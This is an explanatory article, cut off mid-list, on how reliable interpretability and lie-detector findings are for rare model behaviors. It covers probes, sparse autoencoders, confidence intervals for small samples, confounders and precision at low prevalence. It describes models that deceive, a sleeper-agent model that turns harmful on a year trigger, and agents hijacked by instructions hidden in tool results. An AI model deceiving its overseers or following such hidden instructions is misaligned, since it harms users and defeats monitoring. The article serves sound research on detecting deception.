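# How Reliable Are Interpretability Findings About Rare Model Behaviors Such as Deception?

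## What counts as an interpretability finding, and what would make it reliable?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through dozens of layers, and uses the result to choose the next word. Researchers with access to the model can record all of these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard. Safety researchers want to do this partly to detect deception. A model that deceives well writes answers that look just like honest ones, so a sign of deception in its internal states would help catch what reading the answers would miss.

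Several groups have reported such a sign, usually claiming that a particular direction in the model's activations signals lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how such a claim can be false. The researchers rebuilt a direction that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025. It came from true scientific statements, which the model processed once after being told to be honest and once after being told to be dishonest. The new test used yes-or-no questions of fact, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly as an ordinary assistant, but wrongly when told to be a conspiracy theorist or one of 14 other characters with false beliefs. Given one true and one false answer, the direction ranked them correctly about 86% of the time. When both answers followed the same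 character's instructions, the figure dropped to 44%, slightly below chance.

So the direction probably tracked something about the instructions more than the truth of the answers. In the second setup, the true answer is also unlikely and disobeys the instructions, so the wording of the instructions is not the only possible explanation. The 86% result alone would have made the direction look successful.

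### Probes, features and attributions

At each layer, a language model holds a vector of numbers for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word. These numbers are its activations, and in Llama 3.3 70B each vector has 8,192 entries. A probe is a classifier trained on activations to predict some property of the text. A linear probe does this with one weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

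Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The weights are the "direction" in the claim above. For example, with three entries instead of 8,192, let $w = (0.5, -1, 2)$ and $b = -1$. An answer with activations $(2, 0, 1)$ scores 2, and one with activations $(1, 1, 0)$ scores −1.5. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples so that lies tend to score high and honest answers low.

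The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose three lies score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3, and three honest answers score 0.7, −0.4 and −1.5. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5 and a complete reversal gives 0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but using the probe also requires choosing a threshold, which determines what fraction of lies it catches (recall) and what fraction of honest answers it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate).

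A probe needs labels. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard design, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, an encoder computes strengths $z = \sigma(W_{in}h + b_{in})$, where $\sigma$ is typically a function that turns negative values into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{h} = W_{out}z$. Training minimizes

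$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalizes a poor copy, and the second penalizes total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. Suppose the vector is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary has the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first two directions rebuild the vector exactly at strengths 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The third rebuilds it exactly on its own at strength 5, so the penalty is smaller. A feature is a dictionary direction together with its strength. Calling it a feature doesn't imply that the model itself uses that direction as a unit.

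Attribution measures a component's effect on a model's output by interfering with that component. Suppose a model scores a false answer 3.0 units above the true one. Researchers rerun it on the same prompt, but replace the output of one attention head (a subunit that moves information between tokens) with what that head produced on a matching prompt where the model answered honestly. If the gap falls to 1.2, the head's score is 1.2 − 3.0 = −1.8. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) defines the score this way, as the patched run minus the clean run. To find a circuit, researchers average the scores over a dataset and keep the components and connections that pass some cutoff. They hold this small connected set responsible for the behavior. Because of the cutoff, a slight change in an average can produce a visibly different circuit.

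### Three kinds of finding

These tools support different claims, and papers often slide from one to another. The weakest claim is that a detector works. A stronger one is that a feature represents the behavior, and a still stronger one is that a component causes it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder: observed association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. For example, a probe that predicts refusals shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six finer levels, from "some decoder does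 better than a guess made without the activations" to "the account predicts results it was not fitted to".

In practice, the claims differ in what they predict about new data. The claim that a detector works predicts that new lies will score higher than new honest answers in the situations it covers, but it doesn't imply anything about why. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 example involving a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved normally when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when the prompt gave it as 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the activations for the answer "no" from those for "yes". The resulting direction detected the harmful mode with an AUROC above 0.99. They explained that the two modes were so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so the detector's success doesn't show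 that this direction is *the* representation of harmful intent.

A stronger claim is that a feature represents deception. If it does, it should be active whenever the model deceives, across topics and wordings, and inactive when only things that often accompany deception are present, such as fiction or a hostile tone. SAE features can fail to activate when they should, even for trivial concepts. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for "starts with S" that stays inactive on the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its direction.

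If a component causes the behavior, replacing it on new prompts should change how often the model deceives. Barez and colleagues ask for three measurements: how much of the behavior disappears without the component (necessity), how much remains when only that component runs normally (sufficiency), and how far other behaviors stay unaffected (specificity). In the refusal example of Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention shows that changing one spot in the model changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not whether changing other spots would do the same or whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

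### Four tests of a finding

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. "Reproducible" can refer to at least four different experiments, and a finding may pass one and fail another.

One is to resample the data. The standard method is the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original with replacement, so that some examples appear more than once and others not at all. Researchers repeat the analysis on a hundred or more such datasets and see how much the result varies. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used this method on probes that detect moral themes such as care and harm. Over 200 resamples, the researchers compared each new direction with the one from the full data by cosine similarity, which is 1 for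 identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was above 0.80, their threshold for "stable", in layers 6 to 15, and between 0.74 and 0.80 in layers 0 to 5. They warn against relying on the early-layer results. A cosine of 0.8 is still an angle of 37 degrees, although two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be close to perpendicular.

Another is to keep the data and change the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The seed matters a great deal for SAEs, which start from a random dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts a feature as having reappeared if a retrained SAE contains a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The seed matters less for a simple linear probe, since the usual fitting method has a single best solution, but it matters again when developers train many probes and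 keep the best. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained probes with 100 seeds and selected the best on validation data. Its 95% confidence intervals for probes measure how much the result would change with another 100 seeds. Its 95% intervals for language models, which were run once with no randomness, measure the noise from a finite test set, so the two kinds of interval are not interchangeable.

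Researchers can also perturb the inputs in ways that shouldn't change the label, such as rewording a question or changing a name. Or they can change the situation by introducing a new persona, task, or reason to lie. The Moon-landing experiment is an example of this last type. Resampling can be a harder test than rewording, although it seems milder. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits varied more when they resampled the data than when they paraphrased the prompts.

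Barez and colleagues turn part of this into numbers. "Stability" is one of five dimensions on which they propose to judge any interpretability result, and they give three metrics for it. Cross-seed agreement is the average overlap between the results of every pair of seeds:

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Align}(F_i, F_j)$$

$K$ is the number of seeds, and $F_i$ is the set of features or circuit components found with seed $i$. The choice of overlap measure is open. For circuits, a common choice is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits with ten connections each, six of them shared, score 6/14, or about 0.43, rather than 0.6.

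Hyperparameter sensitivity is the best result minus the worst, divided by the average, over a range of reasonable settings such as the choice of layer. Across the 2,000 deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, far more than training data or layer. The metric can understate sensitivity when performance is measured by AUROC, because a useless probe scores 0.5 rather than 0. A probe that is perfect under one setting and useless under another therefore gets a sensitivity of only 0.67.

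Paraphrase consistency compares the effect $s$ of an intervention across rewordings of the same input:

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\text{mean of } s^2}$$

averaged over inputs. If a component has effects of 2 and 4 on two wordings, the consistency is 0.9. With effects of 3 and −3 it is 0. Any constant nonzero effect gets a 1, whatever produces it.

All three metrics have this weakness because they give high scores to results that stay the same. The review's other criteria for probes include performance under different distributions, which it puts under "completeness", and the search for confounding factors, which it puts under "human interpretability". But if a paper reports only the stability scores, the direction that failed on the Moon landing could still get the highest scores.

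### Three causes of failure

The simplest cause is sampling variance. The examples happened to be unrepresentative, and a different sample would have given a different answer. More data reduces this variance, and the bootstrap can roughly estimate its size, though less reliably when there are few examples.

More data does nothing about a confounder, a property that goes together with deception in the dataset and that the method may detect instead. Two lines are enough to show it:

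| System prompt | Answer | Label | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | True | Honest | −1 |
| Conspiracy theorist | False | Lie | +1 |

If a dataset contains thousands of such pairs on different questions, and the probe's score depends only on the system prompt, the AUROC is 1. It stays at 1 under every seed, in practically every bootstrap sample, and when someone rewords the questions. But a true answer after the conspiracy theorist's prompt also scores +1, exactly like a lie, and if all the answers follow that prompt, the AUROC is 0.5. Only this change of situation reveals that the probe responds to the prompt and not to lying.

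When researchers can name a confounder, they can try to remove it. *Molecules Meet Language* (Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that processes molecules as strings of symbols, where probes for chemical properties might be detecting the length of the string instead. The researchers predicted each property from length and similar surface statistics, subtracted that prediction, and tested whether the activations still carried information about the remainder. This is a good check, but it covers only the confounders that someone thought to measure.

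The last cause is a lack of identifiability, which means that several explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data of the same kind. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that is active for "doctor" is then also active for "male", and more examples from that source can't show which one it stands for. The difference matters because the model would be inferring gender from profession only if the neuron stands for "doctor". In this case, a sentence about a man who is not a doctor would resolve the ambiguity. In other cases, the ambiguity comes from the model itself. Networks often contain redundant pathways, each sufficient for the same behavior, so two researchers can find different circuits and both show that theirs works. The SAE example above has a milder version of the problem. Both ways of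 writing $(3, 4)$ were exact, and the choice between them depended on a penalty that the researchers had added.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as the deepest of the field's statistical problems and separates two forms of it because their remedies differ. If many probes or dictionaries fit the same data, restricting which explanations are admissible helps. If the network has several sufficient pathways, researchers need more targeted interventions. The paper also lists a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made, as when researchers conclude from a working detector that "the model represents lying". Its demonstration used BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so the model had learned nothing. A simple probe on the model's activations still predicted the sentiment of film reviews to some degree.

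Méloux and colleagues caution that instability doesn't prove that no unique answer exists, since noise in a finite sample can also cause it. A stable result may still be only one of several equally good answers, because a method with a fixed penalty and a fixed cutoff may return the same one every time.

### Why rare behaviors are harder

Deception that a model commits of its own accord is rare, and rarity aggravates each of these problems.

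With few examples, many explanations fit. An SAE on a layer of 8,192 numbers, with an eightfold expansion, has 65,536 features. Suppose a researcher has eight lies and eight honest answers. A feature that switched on at random for half of all texts would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of being active on all eight lies and none of the honest answers. An SAE made up of such features would contain, on average, one perfect "deception feature" by chance. Real features are neither independent nor active half the time, so the exact figure will differ, but the risk of a chance match grows with the number of features searched. The original dead salmon study showed the same problem in 2009. Researchers put the dead fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some locations in its brain appeared to respond because the analysis did not correct for the number of locations tested.

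Rarity also leads researchers to create their own examples, which can introduce confounders. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks cases that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, where a model sets out to create a false belief for some purpose. Most studies produce lies through role-play, instructions or extra training. One of their examples is a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, which has probably learned a reflex to the name rather than an intention to mislead her. Each of these methods leaves traces in the activations that honest examples lack, and a probe can learn to detect those traces instead of deception. Whether such lies can stand in for spontaneous ones depends on what we mean by deception as well as on statistics.

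Sampling variance also grows when there are few lies, even if there are many honest examples. AUROC is an average over the lies, so with ten lies, each contributes a tenth of the result. If one lie drops from the top of the ranking to the middle of the honest answers, the AUROC falls by 0.05, whether there are a hundred honest answers or a million. With a thousand lies, the same drop would lower it by 0.0005. The bootstrap also becomes less reliable, because when ten lies are resampled with replacement, any particular lie is missing from about 35% of the samples.

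## How much can a small number of deceptive examples show?

Suppose a team trains a lie detector, fixes its threshold, and tests it on 20 new lies. The detector flags 19, a recall of 95%. With 20 other lies of the same kind, it might have flagged 16, or all 20. The 95% is therefore only an estimate of the detector's recall over an unlimited supply of such lies. The possible error in this estimate is separate from any change in the detector if the team refitted it on other data.

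### Recall from 20 lies

If the true recall is $p$ and the lies are independent of one another, the number caught follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, keeps every value of $p$ that would not make the observed result surprising. Its lower end is the recall at which catching 19 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

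$$20p^{19}(1-p) + p^{20} = 0.025, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.751$$

Its upper end is the recall at which catching 19 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$1 - p^{20} = 0.025, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.999$$

The true recall could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 99.9%. The interval has a confidence level of 95%, which means that if many teams repeated the whole exercise, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. More lies narrow it slowly:

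| Lies caught | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93.5% to 96.3% |

Many papers approximate the 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. If a detector catches 19 of 20 lies, the formula gives an interval of 85% to 105%, although a detection rate can't exceed 100%. If it catches all 20, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the detector never misses. The bootstrap also gives a zero-width interval in this case, because every resample of 20 caught lies contains only caught lies. The exact interval for 20 of 20 is 83% to 100%.

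Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested ways of calculating intervals on simulated test results with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the CLT shortcut's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and both the shortcut and the bootstrap did badly on smaller tests. They prefer the Wilson interval, another formula for proportions, because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For 19 of 20, Wilson gives 76% to 99%. The choice between the two hardly matters here, and for a safety claim an interval that is slightly too wide is better than one that is slightly too narrow.

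Comparing detectors on so few lies is even harder. Suppose one detector catches 19 of 20 lies and another catches 16, missing the same lie as the first and three more. If the detectors were equally good, all three lies on which they disagree would favor the same detector a quarter of the time. The gap between 95% and 80% recall is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better.

### When there are no false alarms

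Honest answers are much easier to collect. Suppose the detector raises no false alarm on $n$ of them. If its true false-positive rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so } n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. This 95% bound is one-sided, and the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval gives about $3.7/n$. After 300 clean cases, the false-positive rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, or about 47,000 cases if one is a false alarm.

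The rule is common in medicine, where a trial may see no case of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that seeing no adverse effects doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the trial looked for them. A similar question for a lie detector is what kind of honest answers it was tested on. Thirty thousand answers to trivia questions limit the false-positive rate on trivia questions, but they could be weak evidence about the rate on honest answers in a tense negotiation.

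Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests for harmful model outputs. On 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs, and a model that misbehaves half as often has a 77% chance. A clean run therefore does little to distinguish the two models. Similarly, a test on 520 honest answers would do little to distinguish a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 from one with a rate of 1 in 2,000.

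### The error of an AUROC

AUROC uses the scores themselves, so it might seem to get more out of 20 lies than a count of hits. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked out its standard error for radiologists, who were comparing ways to tell diseased patients from healthy ones. With $A$ for the AUROC, $n_L$ lies and $n_H$ honest answers, it is

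$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_L-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_H-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_L\,n_H}}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random lies both score above one random honest answer, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random lie scores above two random honest answers. Researchers can estimate both from the scores. For planning a study, Hanley and McNeil suggest a simple approximation that assumes exponentially distributed scores:

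$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

An AUROC of 0.95 measured on 20 lies and 20 honest answers has a standard error of about 0.036. Raising the number of honest answers to 1,000 lowers the standard error only to 0.034. With 1,000 honest answers and 100 lies, it falls to 0.015.

The small number of lies limits the precision of an AUROC because the AUROC is an average over the lies, and adding honest answers only makes each lie's contribution more exact. The size of the remaining error depends on the assumed scores. The exponential model assumes more varied scores for lies than for honest answers. If both had bell-shaped scores with equal spread, going from 20 to 1,000 honest answers would lower the error from about 0.032 to 0.022, and adding more would hardly lower it further.

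The usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is inaccurate when the AUROC is near 1. With 20 lies, 1,000 honest answers and an AUROC of 0.95, it runs from 0.88 to 1.02, although no AUROC can exceed 1. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* (Nicholls, 2014), a guide for computational chemists, gives a similar example with ten positives and an AUROC of 0.9, where the interval reaches 1.03. The interval is symmetric, but chance can lower an estimate near 1 much more than it can raise it. The estimates therefore have a long tail toward 0.5, which Hanley and McNeil also saw in simulations, and the lower end of the symmetric interval is too high as well.

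A common fix is to compute the interval for $\ln(A/(1-A))$, which has no upper limit, and convert the ends back. In the same example this gives 0.82 to 0.99. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* compared such methods by simulation and advised against the plain interval. The transformed version performed well with classes of unequal size but poorly when one class had more widely spread scores than the other, which could easily happen if the deceptive examples include many kinds of lies.

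Studies of deception do use samples this small. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence and beliefs about its answers reveal when it deceives without being told to. For one model, a belief score had an AUROC of 0.677 on 24 deceptive responses and 160 others, with a bootstrap interval from 0.564 to 0.788. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives nearly the same interval, 0.55 to 0.80. The score probably does better than chance, but the sample is too small to tell whether it is nearly useless or fairly good.

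### Thresholds chosen on the test data

The calculations for recall and false positives assume that the team fixed the threshold before seeing the test scores. If the team instead lowers the threshold until the detector flags all 20 test lies, the measured recall is 100% by construction. But a new lie is as likely as any of those 20 to have the lowest score of the 21, so the detector has about a 1 in 21 chance of missing it. Similarly, a threshold just above the highest of 100 honest scores gives no false alarms in the test, but the next honest answer has a 1 in 101 chance of being flagged. The test overstates performance even more when the team also uses the test lies to choose the layer or the type of probe, much as testing thousands of candidate features produces chance matches.

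Keeping separate lies for training, for setting the threshold and for testing would avoid this, but a team with very few lies hardly has enough to split three ways. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten dishonest answers and 340 honest ones from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. They fixed the probes' settings in advance because holding out any of so few dishonest answers for tuning would have been unrealistic. For the five best types of probe, training on all the honest answers gave an AUROC 0.055 higher on average than training on equal numbers of honest and dishonest answers.

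A few lies may be enough to train a useful probe. But Tyagi and Heimersheim used a separate test set, in which half the examples were dishonest, to confirm that their probes worked. A team that knew of only three lies could train the same probe but would have almost no way to check it.

Testing a probe at a strict threshold requires enough honest answers, however many deceptive ones there are. With 50 honest answers, the measured false-positive rate can be 0% or 2% but not 1%. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore gives no recall at a 1% false-positive rate for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives. On deception data with enough negatives that was unlike their training data, its five probes had AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.72, with intervals less than 0.1 wide, but caught only 2% to 8% of the deceptive cases at that false-positive rate.

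### A thousand lies from 20 scenarios

All of these formulas also assume that the examples are independent, which is often untrue of test sets for deception. Researchers write a few scenarios, vary the wording, and sample many responses to each version. If a model lies about insider trading in the same way in 50 responses to one scenario, those lies may all get similar scores, and the detector will catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

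A rough correction is to divide the number of examples by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of examples per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same scenario. For example, if 200 lies come from ten scenarios, 20 from each, and the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so they carry about as much information as 19 independent lies.

The bootstrap can handle this if it draws whole families of scenarios. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of how well language models defend against social engineering, does this with a benchmark of 20 families. Each bootstrap round draws 20 families with replacement and keeps every variant of each, so a family drawn twice counts twice. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Every model gets the same draws, which makes comparisons between models more precise. According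 to the paper, the intervals describe variation across the scenarios the researchers built and don't guarantee results in actual use.

Treating responses to the same prompt as independent can make confidence intervals far too narrow. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) studied panels of 500 simulated respondents generated from only 57 to 120 distinct prompts. Resampling prompts instead of respondents made the median interval 2.27 times wider, though all 20 intervals still excluded zero and the paper's conclusions held. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an interpretability study, had 670 responses from 52 prompts. Where it lacked the individual judgments needed for a bootstrap, it used a sample size of 52 instead of 670, which makes the interval about 3.6 times wider.

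Drawing whole scenarios doesn't help much when there are only five of them. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, standard errors adjusted for grouping were also too small on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every test size they tried. For a team with few scenarios, writing ten new ones usually helps more than sampling a thousand more responses from the existing ones.

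### From recall to precision

None of these measures tells a user how often a flag is right. That share is the precision, and it also depends on the prevalence, the share of cases in actual use that are lies. With recall $R$, false-positive rate $F$ and prevalence $\pi$, the detector correctly flags a share $\pi R$ of all cases and wrongly flags a share $(1-\pi)F$. So

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

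Suppose a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate is run on a million answers, of which 1 in 10,000 is a lie. It flags 95 of the 100 lies and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest answers. Of its 10,094 flags, 95 are correct, a precision of 0.94%.

The 20 lies from the start of the section leave the recall uncertain, but this barely affects the precision, which would be 0.74% with a recall of 75% and 0.99% with a recall of 99.9%. The false-positive rate matters far more. If the 1% rate came from one false alarm among 100 honest answers, its exact interval runs from 0.025% to 5.4%, and the precision could be anywhere from 0.2% to 27%. The team would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,500 for half of all flags to be correct at this prevalence. Confirming that rate would take more than 31,000 honest cases without a false alarm, by the rule of three.

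AUROC is the same at every prevalence, so it cannot show on its own what share of a detector's flags would be right. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as its main measure because the paper studies how well a model's internal states separate lies from truth. AUROC is reasonable for that purpose, and the paper leaves strict false-positive limits to future work.

### Rare attacks on AI agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) measured the size of the problem for a different rare event, the hijacking of AI agents. These agents do tasks by calling tools such as email or banking software, and attackers can hide instructions in what a tool sends back. The study tested detectors that look for hijacked sessions in the record of an agent's tool calls. These detectors don't read activations, but the arithmetic of rare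 events is the same. In eleven earlier evaluations that the researchers reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Their main test set had 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions. One detector, a logistic regression on tool counts and simple behavioral features, had an AUROC of 0.879. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test set, it caught 77% of the attacks and flagged 19% of the harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every attack it caught.

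The detector's precision depended as much on the kind of harmless session as on the number of attacks. It flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. With attacks making up 2% of sessions, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. A lie detector's precision would likewise depend on whether the honest answers include fiction, jokes and honest mistakes.

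A detector that read the full text did much better, with an AUROC of 0.999 and no false alarms. However, Abbasi and colleagues had only 825 harmless sessions, so they put the upper bound on its false-positive rate at 0.4%. That bound guarantees a precision of at least 77% at 2% prevalence, but only about 2% at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. The detector had also mostly learned traces of how the benchmark's sessions were generated, and its AUROC on another benchmark was 0.52.

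Fixing a threshold in advance avoids one bias, but the threshold can still be wrong for a new domain. When the researchers held out a whole domain, such as email or coding, and its tools, the logistic regression flagged 50% to 72% of the harmless sessions in that domain.

An earlier version of the study simulated rarity by discarding attacks until they made up 2% of the data. Keeping all the attacks and entering 2% as the prevalence in the precision formula gave a much narrower interval. For the study's measure of ranking quality at that prevalence, the old method's interval was 2.46 times as wide. The formula works only if the team knows the prevalence, which is very hard to estimate for spontaneous deception.

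### Whether a weak flag is worth having

A detector with a precision of 0.076 can still help a team that can't review every session, if the team reviews the ones it flags. In the main test of Abbasi and colleagues, the logistic regression would flag 203 of every 1,000 sessions if 2% of sessions were attacks. Someone who reviewed all 203 would see 77% of the attacks, compared with about 20% for someone who picked 203 sessions at random. A second detector, a small neural network that processed the tool calls in order, would flag only 58 sessions, which would include 68% of the attacks.

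*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for detectors of AI-generated images. A score may be good enough for deciding which images to examine first but far too weak to justify accusing anyone in public. Similarly, a lie detector needs much less precision to send an answer to a reviewer than to shut down a model automatically.

In the example where 1 in 10,000 answers is a lie, about one flag in 106 is right, which still makes flagged answers about 94 times as likely to be lies as answers picked at random. Suppose a second check on the 10,094 flagged answers catches 90% of the lies among them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers. It would keep about 86 lies and 100 honest answers, raising the precision from under 1% to 46%.

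But the second check has to be able to recognize a lie, and its mistakes have to be independent of the detector's. Reviewers who only read the answers may miss lies, since a good lie reads like an honest answer. A second probe trained on the same data may repeat the detector's mistakes. For example, if both respond to role-play instead of lying, the second probe will confirm most of the detector's false alarms.

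## Does a deception probe change when it is refitted on resampled data?

The intervals for a fixed detector describe how its results would vary on other test cases. They don't account for the lies used to train it also being a sample. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* acknowledges this limit of its own bootstrap, which resampled the test prompts but kept the same trained models, and it widens some intervals to include the variation between training runs. The equivalent for a probe is to draw a new training sample, refit the probe and see what changes.

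The probe's direction, its scores on individual answers and its overall accuracy can each change without the others. Suppose the first two entries of the activation vector have always been equal, with lies at $(1, 1)$ and honest answers at $(-1, -1)$. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ and one with weights $(0, 1)$ have perpendicular directions, but their scores match on every answer. The scores would differ only on an answer whose two entries were unequal, such as one at $(1, -1)$. Probes with equal accuracy can also disagree about individual answers. If two probes each catch 16 of 20 lies but miss none of the same ones, they have the same recall and disagree on eight of the 20.

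### One best probe for each dataset

A common kind of linear probe is a regularized logistic regression. Fitting it means finding the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer. The first term penalizes scores on the wrong side of zero, and the second penalizes large weights. As a function of the weights, the sum is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A seed may change where the search starts, but not where the bottom is.

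Seeds therefore matter little for such probes. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) refitted linear probes with six to ten seeds, mostly on models trained on the board game Othello. The probes' skill score moved by at most 0.0007, even though the seeds also changed which data were held out. Probes that are small neural networks have no such guarantee. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), their AUROC varied by 0.003 to 0.014 depending on the starting weights. The variation can be larger on unfamiliar data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.10 across five seeds for one probe of a model's uncertainty, on a task unlike its training data.

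But the shape of the loss depends on the training sample and on the regularization strength $\lambda$. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, fitted logistic regressions to activations recorded while Gemma 2 9B judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at all four regularization strengths they tried, including none, but the 30 SAE features that each probe weighted most heavily changed. The unregularized probe's top 30 shared about 23 features with the top 30 at the weakest regularization, 18 at the next and only 4 at the strongest.

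A top-30 list can change more than the direction does because small shifts reorder the features near the cutoff, but that probably doesn't fully explain an overlap of only 4 in 30. Training accuracy was almost no help in choosing between these probes, so the features the chosen probe appeared to rely on would have depended on $\lambda$.

### More dimensions than examples

Many directions can fit equally well because activation vectors have so many entries. Suppose a team has 200 labelled answers from a model with 8,192 entries per vector. Giving each answer a chosen score means solving 200 equations with 8,192 unknowns. Unless some of the equations conflict, there are infinitely many solutions. The team could add any vector perpendicular to all 200 activation vectors to one solution without changing any training score. These perpendicular vectors form a space of at least 7,992 dimensions.

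Regularization selects one solution by penalizing large weights. The resulting $w$ is always a weighted sum of the training activations, so refitting on a new sample can change it. If honesty and deception differ strongly along one direction, most samples will produce a probe close to that direction. If the difference is weak, or spread over many correlated entries, each sample can produce a different direction that works about as well.

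### How to refit a probe

A refitting study can proceed as follows:

1. Set aside test scenarios that never enter a training sample.
2. Draw the remaining scenarios with replacement, keeping all variants of a scenario together. Draw scenarios that contain lies separately from those with only honest answers.
3. Fit the probe from scratch. If the original analysis used the data to choose the layer, $\lambda$ or the type of probe, repeat that choice each time.
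4. Convert the weights to the original activation scale and compute the cosine similarity between refits.
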